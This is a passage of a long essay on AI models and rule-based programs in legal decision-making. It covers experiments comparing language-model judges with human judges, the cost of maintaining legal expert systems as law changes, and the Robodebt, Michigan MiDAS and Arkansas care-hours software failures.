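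In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges. The appeal came from a real war crimes case. The question was whether a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities could be guilty of aiding the crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them. Half of the judges received a precedent that required specific direction, and half received one that did not. The description of the defendant also varied. He was either remorseful and had joined a reconciliation commission, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal.

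GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in the same experiment. The federal judges gave the precedent less weight and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran prompted GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but it remained a "formalist", someone who applies legal rules whatever the consequences.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), used a car accident because a war crimes appeal is not typical of the cases judges decide. It repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. A passenger had won $750,000 for pain and suffering from the friend who was driving. The judge had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or the law of Nebraska, which did not cap them. The experimenters varied where the accident happened,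 which party deserved more sympathy, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a plain rule and apply the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota uses a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy affected neither the judges nor GPT-5. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones without a reasoning stage, and the difference was small.

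These results are impressive, but they are little evidence of how a model handles the penumbra. The experiment needed a correct answer in every version, so its designers built the South Dakota version to point to the state where both parties lived, which is how precedent and the leading legal restatement treat such cases. The standard was vaguely worded, but doctrine had largely settled how it applied to these facts. GPT-5 showed that it could find the settled answer despite the vague wording, a useful skill that the nationality program lacked.

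Posner and Saran are also cautious about calling a judge's departure from the expected answer an "error". Under a standard, the judge may be using the discretion it gives. This could excuse some departures in South Dakota, but hardly any under the Wyoming rule. Legal realists, who hold that judges bend rules for moral and practical reasons, would add that some bending keeps the law acceptable to the public. The judges also had only 50 minutes for an imaginary case, so they may have taken less care than they would in court.

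Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the same trait on a larger scale, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to predict what a judge would decide reduced this tendency slightly. Whoever writes the instruction therefore strongly influences the outcome, and the parties may never see that instruction.

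### Repeating the question and changing the advocate

Katz and Zamir also found that models varied much less than people, but an earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, had a model summarise the facts and arguments, and asked three 2024 models who should win. They asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, with randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

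The difference probably lies mostly in the cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose disputes that had split experienced judges. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model found none of the analysis unsound. The answers differed only in the weight they gave the same considerations. Hart's account would lead us to expect this in the penumbra, except that a court doesn't normally decide the same appeal twenty times. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's Supreme Court.

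Their percentages describe old models and should not be quoted as current failure rates. Vernie and Grabmair's experiment showed that models from early 2026 still disagree with one another about what provisions mean. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far newer models' decisions depend on who argues the case. They used 15 split appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge, in 24,000 trials. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time before a judge that looked only at the merits.

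None did. With the large commercial models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the stronger advocate won about 60% of the time on average, and between about 65% and 79% of the time in each model's most lopsided pairing. One version of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that courts could run on their own computers, sided with the stronger advocate in about 90% of such contests.

Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge may score low on persuadability because it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. The least persuadable judge in the lopsided contests was GPT-5-nano, a small model running with minimal reasoning. Human judges presumably favour better advocates too, but Suttle (2026) concedes in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows by how much, because finding out would mean running the experiment on them.

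### What "landscaping" means

American judges often ask what a word means to ordinary speakers. A language model might seem to have an advantage here, since it is trained on more ordinary English than any judge has read. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted one in 2024 for a case that depended on whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes an event where Newsom recalled that the dictionaries hadn't produced a clear test, so he and his clerk asked ChatGPT, at first mostly for fun.

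Newsom asked what "landscaping" ordinarily means, and has said that judges should not ask a model to answer the question before the court. The court decided the case on other grounds. In a later case, on whether a robber who points a gun at someone has "physically restrained" them, Newsom described models as an aid to use alongside dictionaries.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models track ordinary usage, using 138 insurance disputes on which earlier researchers had collected the views of more than 1,300 Americans. They worded the question about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions asked whether the policy covered the loss, some whether it did not, and some whether the model disagreed with a statement that it did. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict in all nine wordings.

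That figure makes the models look worse than they were. A question like "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people too, and most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict on 125 of the 138 disputes in at least seven of the nine wordings. On the plainest wording, its answers could predict the majority human view 83% of the time, after the researchers had used the human answers to set the cut-off. Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. One wrong answer in six is a lot for a tool that might change the outcome of a case, and a lawyer who knows that wording matters can keep rephrasing the question until the model agrees.

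Commercial models of 2025 had a similar weakness. Carissa Chen, then a research fellow at Harvard, tested 16 of them on 100 questions of interpretation from past disputes, using more than 800,000 queries. An irrelevant remark, such as a claim that red is the best colour in the world, could affect whether a model called a tomato a vegetable.

Other work is more encouraging. Posner and Saran cite an experiment in which Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects were vehicles under Hart's rule. GPT's answers matched people's reasonably well. Arbel (2026), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three studies of how laypeople judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced some patterns that legal doctrine would not predict, such as laypeople's tendency to judge negligence more by whether someone behaved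 as others do than by costs and benefits.

Suppose a future model could predict popular usage perfectly, and it predicted that 60% of Americans would call the trampoline landscaping. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions, and on that view 60% might be enough. But a judge interpreting an insurance contract could instead have to choose the reading that favours the customer, or the one that fits the rest of the policy. The 60% figure is evidence, and the judge still has to decide how much weight to give it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that a confident "yes" from a model hides this choice, because the answer looks like a fact about English.

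### Consistency, agreement and authority

People debating AI judges often conflate whether a model is consistent, whether it agrees with human judges, and whether it has the authority to settle a doubtful case.

Consistency means giving the same answer to the same case, no matter how often or in what words someone asks. It is an engineering problem, and better models can probably solve most of it. But a model can be consistent and still be useless. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked in the plainest wording.

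Agreement with judges is harder to assess. Where the law is settled, GPT-5's perfect score suggests that good models already match what doctrine requires, at least on problems like the car accident. In the split appeals, the three main models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested sided with the court between 46% and 54% of the time, but the judges had disagreed among themselves, so the court's decision is a partly arbitrary benchmark. Better models may predict majorities more accurately, but somebody would still have to choose between predicting what judges do and applying what they say the law is. A model that faithfully imitated the 61 federal judges would have got the accident case wrong nearly half the time.

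No test score can show that a model has authority. When a court decides that a bicycle is a vehicle, the decision binds people because the legal system gave the court that job, and the losing side can appeal or persuade the legislature to change the rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that reliance on models moves this power to whoever designs and deploys them. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that private interests shape the models.

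Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a perfectly accurate AI judge would be undesirable because its output would rest on correlations in legal texts, whereas a valid judgment must rest on reasons of the right kind. Posner similarly worries that the reasons a model prints may not be what produced its answer. But as a student of legal realism, he also thinks that how judges justify decisions differs from how they make them. If so, requiring the true reasons would disqualify many human judgments too. Suttle's argument from accountability avoids this difficulty, because citizens can hold a judge responsible for a decision regardless of how the judge reached it.

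A model could still be given authority. Australia made the medical panel's Statements binding on its veterans' department, and a legislature could presumably do the same for a model's reading of a statute. Parties to a contract could also agree to accept a model's reading. The authority would come from the people who made the arrangement and could undo it, and a more capable model would only make the arrangement more attractive. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a more cautious arrangement, in which a model helps to write the judgment and the human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. That control could become nominal if automation bias leads the judge to defer to the model.

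In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said he would rather have a person decide a close case, even by tossing a coin, because people could then argue about the decision. To follow that advice, a court or benefit office needs to know which cases are close, and Gardner gave her program the job of identifying them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a way to do this in online moderation. A model applies several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to a person. Chen similarly suggests that when many models agree under many wordings, the meaning may be settled.

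In the split appeals, a steady answer was poor evidence that a case was easy. Judges had disagreed about all 500, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of them. Only 24 questions drew inconsistent answers from all three main models. The signal will get weaker as models become more consistent. An office would probably do better to have the model write the best argument for each side, as HYPO did, and let an official judge whether the losing argument is serious.

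## What does it cost to keep a system correct when the law changes?

A legislature can change a rule even when everyone agrees on what it means, so a program that applies law can become wrong overnight. A program that diagnoses faults in a machine, by contrast, can run almost unchanged until the machine is obsolete. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, called maintenance the greatest barrier to the routine use of legal expert systems. They were building maintenance tools, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but they also had figures from British Coal, the state mining company, whose clerks handled claims for injuries at work.

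Each year the clerks had to take into account up to 25 relevant court judgments, up to 20 new statutory instruments (laws made by ministers), 10 technical instructions and 10 to 15 changes in company policy. British Coal expected another 30 changes from other sources, such as new medical opinion on what causes dermatitis, or a firm of solicitors starting to sue sooner. In total, that was up to 100 changes a year, or about two a week.

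### One definition, three provisions

British social security law at the time defined "pensionable age" as 65 for a man and 60 for a woman. Suppose an invented Act uses this definition in three places. It gives a pension to people who have reached pensionable age, unemployment benefit to people who have not, and a fuel grant to people who live alone and will have reached it by 1 January 1993. A programmer who asks an experienced clerk how to decide women's claims might write these rules:

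```
pension(X) if woman(X) and age(X) >= 60
job_benefit(X) if woman(X) and out_of_work(X) and age(X) < 60
fuel_grant(X) if woman(X) and lives_alone(X) and born_by(X, 1_jan_1933)
```

All three are correct. The last one uses a date because the claim form asks for a date of birth.

Parliament then raises women's pensionable age to 65 from April 1992. This amends one line of the Act, but the programmer has to change three rules. A search for "60" finds the first two, along with any rule about 60 days' notice, but misses the third. If the programmer updates the pension rule but forgets the unemployment benefit rule, an unemployed woman of 62 gets neither, because the system treats her as too young for the pension and too old for the benefit.

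The programmer could instead have followed the layout of the Act:

```
pensionable_age(X, 65) if man(X)
pensionable_age(X, 60) if woman(X)
reached(X, D) if pensionable_age(X, A) and age_on(X, D) >= A

pension(X) if reached(X, today)
job_benefit(X) if out_of_work(X) and not reached(X, today)
fuel_grant(X) if lives_alone(X) and reached(X, 1_jan_1993)
```

Now the programmer changes one number, and the change applies to all three provisions. The old definition still applies to claims about days before April 1992, so a careful programmer keeps both versions and records when each was in force.

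The second version is an example of isomorphism, which means matching the rules in a program one to one with their source provisions. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, relaxed this slightly by letting one provision become several rules if the programming language required it, but they did not let a rule merge several provisions. Their tools linked each rule to its source and put a warning triangle on any rule whose source had changed.

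Bench-Capon and Coenen built a pilot for British Coal in six person-months, although two of the three developers had never built a legal system before. This suggests that isomorphism, which means matching the structure of the program to that of its source texts, helps beginners. The pilot is little evidence of how isomorphism affects years of upkeep, and they accepted that a single case could not prove their argument. Isomorphism also helps less when a change does not start in a text. Bench-Capon and Coenen pointed out that clerks' guidance is written down too, so programmers can treat it like a statute. But somebody first has to notice a change in practice, such as solicitors suing sooner, and add it to the guidance.

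### When the statute is a mess

Marek Sergot, of the Imperial College group, objected that isomorphism suits only well-organised law. After years of amendments, a statute's structure may no longer match the problem it deals with, and a program that mirrors the statute will have the same flaw.

Sergot had seen this in supplementary benefit, Britain's last-resort payment for people whose income did not meet their needs. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, describes how the Imperial group began translating the rules into logic in April 1986. The law filled some 600 pages, of which about 120 dealt with entitlement. Two people with no experience of such work wrote the first version in about two months. It had some 450 clauses, and the group estimated that it covered about 90% of the relevant law. But they called such statistics "largely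 meaningless", because they had worked without legal experts and might have missed problems.

The problems the group did find show how bad structure makes a system harder to maintain. One regulation counted people as in full-time work if they worked at least 35 hours a week, with some exceptions. One exception was for certain self-employed people who were "working within the meaning of" the same rule. In a literal translation, the rule and the exception depend on each other, so the program never stops. Removing the loop by logic alone produces an exception that nobody can satisfy. The group decided that the phrase must refer only to the 35-hour condition here, but in a later passage it seemed to refer to the whole rule, so they needed two versions of it. Anyone who amended the rule afterwards would have to know why there were two.

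Bench-Capon and Coenen replied to Sergot that Parliament will probably keep amending a bad statute in its existing form, so a programmer who has reorganised it more tidily must work out afresh where each amendment belongs. This is a good answer for small amendments, but it doesn't help when the whole law is replaced. In April 1988, only two years after the project had begun, income support replaced supplementary benefit. Bench-Capon and Coenen admitted that little can be done when the law changes "root and branch".

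Bench-Capon (1989) argued in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* that if a program's rules follow the layout of the legislation, a property called isomorphism, a programmer should be able to delete a superseded provision and put in the new one. He noted that commercial developers paid isomorphism little attention, and one of his own examples weakens the case for it. The Department of Social Security used a program to help clerks tell people what pension to expect, in more than 300,000 cases a year. Its rules did not follow the layout of the legislation, yet it paid back its development cost in less than a year. A program that saves money so quickly is worth having even if a large amendment later forces a rewrite.

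### XCON and its 6,200 rules

The most frequently quoted maintenance figures come from outside law. XCON checked customers' orders for the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts should fit into their cabinets. Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. By 1987 it had 6,200, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new programming language.

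*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) gives a similar figure, 40–50%, and describes the upkeep as expensive. Its source is a 1988 publication by Judith Bachant, who also co-wrote the 1987 paper, so it does little to confirm the earlier figure.

This may have been difficult partly because each rule's effect depended on the rules around it. In a comment on *AI memories*, a blog post about the industry, someone who helped bring XCON into Digital recalls that new rules regularly sent the program into a loop. The developers eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order. This is one person's recollection, long after the event, but it would help explain why the program became harder to change as it grew.

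Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, says that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for the work.

XCON's rate of change does not apply to law. Digital kept releasing new products, whereas a statute rarely has half its provisions change in one year. A system can also survive heavy upkeep, as XCON did because Digital depended on it to fill orders and kept paying for the work.

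University projects had no customer like that. Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, described the problem in a talk reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI: Don't believe the hype*. When Parliament enacted a new rule, the academics who had built the program had moved on, and staff at the organisation using it often could not work in a programming language that only researchers were comfortable with. Universities have even less reason than businesses to maintain a program, since grants pay for new research and doctoral students leave after the thesis.

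### Answers from old law

A language model has no rules for anyone to amend, but the law can still change after its training ends. In Germany, a tenant objecting to an eviction on grounds of hardship used to need a signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that learned only the old rule would treat an objection emailed in February 2025 as invalid, and a tenant who relied on it might give up their home.

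*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes this case among 312 questions on German statutes that had changed. The researchers put the questions about recent amendments to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training had ended before the changes. Without access to outside texts, the models did much worse on these questions. The questions target changed provisions, so the results don't show how often the problem would affect ordinary enquiries.

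Models also make the opposite mistake and apply newer law to older facts. Even the strongest models in the study, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, did this frequently. In another question, a police officer orders a blood test from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that August would have allowed it.

Training a newer model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) tested whether models could recite versions of Chinese legal provisions from 2000 to 2025. They did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, around the end of their training, and worse on older and newer ones. A court needs the older versions too, because it normally applies the law in force at the time of the events.

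*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions, some from as early as 1935, cited at least one provision that the legislature had since amended or repealed. In one case from 2014, a dead woman's sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's text would award her the money.

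They then measured the effect on 13 open-weight models. They gave each model the right section, in either its old or current version, and had the answers marked out of ten by Thai bar examiners' standards. Reading the current text of an amended section instead of the old text lowered scores by 0.25 points on average. The loss was 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule itself, and there was none where it had changed only the wording. For repealed law, which is missing from the current statute book, the loss was 0.79 points.

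These averages are small, but a reversed verdict is still serious for the person affected. The error is also easy to miss because both versions usually have the same section number. A lawyer who checks only that the cited section exists and covers the right subject will find nothing wrong.

### Does retrieval make updating cheap?

The usual reply is that a model doesn't need to remember the law, because a program can retrieve the relevant provision from an official source and give it to the model with the question. When the law changes, someone adds the new text with its date, without having to retrain the model or rewrite three rules about pensionable age.

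There is good evidence that searching only the law in force at the relevant time improves the answers. Prior and colleagues built two systems that worked out the date of the events and then searched only the versions in force on that date. Both did substantially better on every type of question. Ordinary web search helped less reliably and tended to bring in current law for past events. In the Thai experiments, switching the search from current law to the law in force on the date of the decision recovered part of the lost points, but only for models that used the search tool.

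The saving in money is harder to document, and follows mainly from how retrieval works. It requires someone to keep a dated collection of the law. Britain, Australia and Canada publish statutes as they stood on a given day. Germany has no official database of this kind that a computer can easily read, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. The Thai collection holds 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections. Such a collection is expensive to maintain, but one public body can maintain it for everyone, whereas every owner of a rule-based program had to translate each amendment separately.

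Even a collection of statutes that records when each version applied leaves gaps. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a binding court decision can change the effect of a provision without changing its wording. British Coal's clerks had to deal with 15 to 25 such judgments a year. The relevant date can also be disputed. A tenancy case may involve the dates of the lease, the notice and the lawsuit, and different rules may depend on different dates.

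Access to current law also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models with a search of the law in force, and the best scored 7.78 out of ten. Most of its lost marks must have come from something other than outdated law, such as failing to find the right section or misapplying it.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers withdraw old models, and an office that rents one has to move to its replacement. The replacement could answer any question differently, even if the law has not changed.

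The models in Vernie and Grabmair's experiment often disagreed about the same provision, which gives a rough idea of the risk of upgrading a model. A routine upgrade may change fewer answers, because those models were not successive versions of one product. But a better model can still get some cases wrong that its predecessor got right.

Prompts and tools that work with one model may not work with its replacement. Staff usually develop prompts by trial and error with one model, and Purushothama and colleagues showed how much a verdict can depend on wording. In the Thai tests, access to a search tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six, so an office whose current model benefits from searching can't assume that the next one will.

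The office has to test the system again after every change to the law or the model. Suppose it keeps 300 decided cases for testing. If Parliament amends pensionable age, perhaps 20 are affected, and staff can tell which ones. If the supplier replaces the model, the office must run all 300, and should run each several times because some models answer the same case differently from one run to the next. The computing is cheap, but if 15 answers come out differently, an experienced officer has to read those cases and decide which answer was right.

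The test cases need upkeep too. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published a set of questions based on Thai law as it stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in one part of it were out of date, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage, so a model that gives the current age could be marked wrong. They also examined 53 sets of legal test questions from 19 jurisdictions and concluded that none graded models on which version of the law they applied. *LexKairos* (2026), one of the 53, comes close, since it tests models on whether a given version was in force on a given date.

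### Who pays

An institution with a rule-based program paid for nearly all of the program's upkeep and knew how much it spent. It employed the programmers or hired a contractor, and it had a list of changes they still had to make, as the Australian veterans' department did. A program with an outdated rule gave wrong answers without warning, just as a language model does, but someone could find the rule and see that nobody had changed it.

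With a rented model, the supplier pays for the training and spreads the cost over many customers. This saves a lot of money for a small office that could never have afforded Digital's training scheme. But the supplier also decides when the model changes, and has little reason to check how the new one handles one country's rules on fuel grants, so the office must do that. If the office has no test cases, it can easily skip the check because nothing visibly breaks, and the people who receive wrong decisions are then harmed.

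An office can avoid forced replacements by running an openly released model on its own computers, which it would then have to maintain. In the Thai tests, the best such model scored 6.39, against 7.78 for the best model overall. The office can instead have a model draft rules for an ordinary rule engine, as Han and colleagues did with income tax. Their program followed the structure of the tax form rather than the statute, so when the tax authority changes a line of the form, a model can redraft the matching part of the program in minutes, and the reviewer knows where to start checking.

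## When these systems were wrong, who noticed?

An office that skips its checks may never learn that its program is wrong, but the people who receive its decisions often find out quickly. In Australia, Michigan and Arkansas, government software cut or reclaimed benefits on a large scale. Claimants complained early, and some officials already knew, or could easily have found out, that the complaints were justified. Repairing most of the damage still took years of lawsuits and inquiries.

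### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. Claimants report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for a fortnight depends on the earnings in that fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what a person had earned over the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out what the program did with that figure:

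1. It divided the person's income for the year by 26 to get an average fortnight.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, it assumed that the person had under-reported, and invited them to prove otherwise.
4. If they did not, the department demanded repayment of the benefit it linked to the "missing" income.

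Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the second half and correctly reported no income. The program spread her A$13,000 pay evenly across the year, so it counted A$500 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits. She could disprove the resulting debt with payslips, but the scheme went back to 2010–11, and few people keep payslips for that long. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) concludes that many people effectively had no way to contest their debts.

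Averaging income is accurate only for people with steady pay. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), the law professor Terry Carney says the department's own data showed that just 7% of its clients had steady pay. Imperial College's nationality program also treated missing evidence as proof, but nobody was billed as a result.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from about 381,000 of them. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites a later public inquiry's higher figures of 526,000 people and 794,000 debts, though the total value is almost the same.

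The Department of Social Services had legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal taken to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the department that would run the scheme, had intentionally misled officials helping to prepare the proposal.

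By the end of 2016, people were publicly criticizing the scheme's accuracy, and some were suggesting it was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The Commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corruption, and did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because a criminal court could not have heard their key admissions.

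The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, got the law right. In March 2017 Carney, a tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why these debts were unlawful. The minister Bill Shorten later told Parliament that the inquiry had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Carney puts the number of rulings at 220.

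The government did not appeal these rulings or change the program. An appeal would have made the rulings public, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the department was "shielded from the adverse publicity". Other people kept getting the same letters after these claimants won. Carney calculates that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the false debts.

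A public court finally stopped the scheme. The government cancelled the debt in the first test case in May 2019, shortly before the hearing, which left the Federal Court with nothing to decide. It also cancelled the debt in the second case but would not pay interest on the money it had collected, so the case went ahead. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and in November the court ruled the second claimant's debt invalid.

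The government then cancelled or refunded the debts. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million. The judge called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The public inquiry, a Royal Commission that reported in 2023, obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Some claimants used this evidence to argue that the 2021 settlement was unfair (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025).

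The court approved a second settlement in June 2026, with another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. Under the proposed terms, those who had paid a debt based wholly on averaging could expect a fixed payment of A$750 to A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Carney puts the scheme's total cost to the government at A$2.4 billion.

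### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, a program called MiDAS decided without human involvement whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud. The State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023) dates these decisions to between October 2013 and August 2015.

According to the claimants' account, as summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the program looked for mismatches between what claimants and their employers had reported. It could also create a mismatch by spreading a person's pay evenly over three months, much as Robodebt spread it over a year. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and counted a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. Neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire proves the deliberate falsehood that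 fraud requires.

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the program wrongly accused about 40,000 people and that its error rate reached 93%. That rate applies only to fraud findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The program also went through old claims, some from as early as 2007, so it accused people who had stopped claiming years before and had no reason to check for messages.

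The state took wages and tax refunds from people it accused of unemployment fraud, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) records. Democratic legislators quoted in Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* said some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

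Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through lawsuits that began in 2015. The agency refunded US$20.8 million, but the state resisted paying damages until its Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. The state then agreed to pay another US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the program's conclusions. Even then, not everyone who was falsely accused qualified for money (Michigan Public, 2022).

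### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with a formula from InterRAI, an international group of health researchers. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and a kind of flowchart used about 60 of the answers to put the person into a category with a set number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

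*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the case against the state, says that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, typically of 20% to 50%. The plaintiffs put the average cut at 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

In federal court, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas asked Brant Fries, a professor who had developed the formula, to work out by hand which category one of the plaintiffs, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. During a break, the state's lawyers discovered that the program had used the wrong calculation for her. The software supplier had installed a version of the formula that left out problems related to diabetes, which Fries later reported had disadvantaged about 19% of the people on the programme. The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds more. According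 to De Liban, the nurses said, "It's not me; it's the computer." They did not know how the program worked, so they could not have told anyone about these errors.

These errors are hard to separate from a policy of giving less care. Fries did not accept that leaving out diabetes was an error, since New York used the same version. The formula only set how much care one category should get relative to another. The state chose the actual hours, so correct software could still have left some people without enough help. State officials argued that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, and that many people had gained hours.

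The state restored Jacobs's hours, and the federal judge required it to explain its decisions better. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the cuts for the plaintiffs in a second lawsuit. The state later lost that case, and the legislature told it to give up the formula. The replacement was simpler but found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* says that many of them lost their care before they could appeal.

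### Why such simple programs count

These programs were all less ambitious than the early legal expert systems. Robodebt did a division and a subtraction, and MiDAS compared figures and counted days. Arkansas's formula came closest to an expert system because it turned specialists' knowledge into rules, but it fits on about 20 printed pages.

They belong in the comparison because they applied explicit rules to the facts of individual cases, as the Dutch housing program and the Australian veterans' program did. Leaving them out because they were crude would also make the record of rule-based programs look better than it was.

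The three programs also met most of the conditions that allowed others to last. Robodebt's written policy was the department's own mistaken reading of the law. Robodebt applied this faulty rule to hundreds of thousands of people, while a solicitor who relied on a faulty rule in the Latent Damage System might have misadvised one or two clients. Robodebt also made claimants disprove a debt, whereas the Australian veterans' program put the burden of ruling out a claim on officials.

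A more elaborate system might not have been safer. In Colorado in the mid-2000s, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into a public benefits system, and it denied pregnant women health cover they were entitled to.

### Errors between program and user

Correct rules do not guarantee correct decisions either. In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, de Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002) drew on earlier studies to identify five causes of wrong decisions that arise from how a program and its user interact, rather than from the program's knowledge base or reasoning. They then used the list to look for risks in a Dutch municipality's program for general income support.

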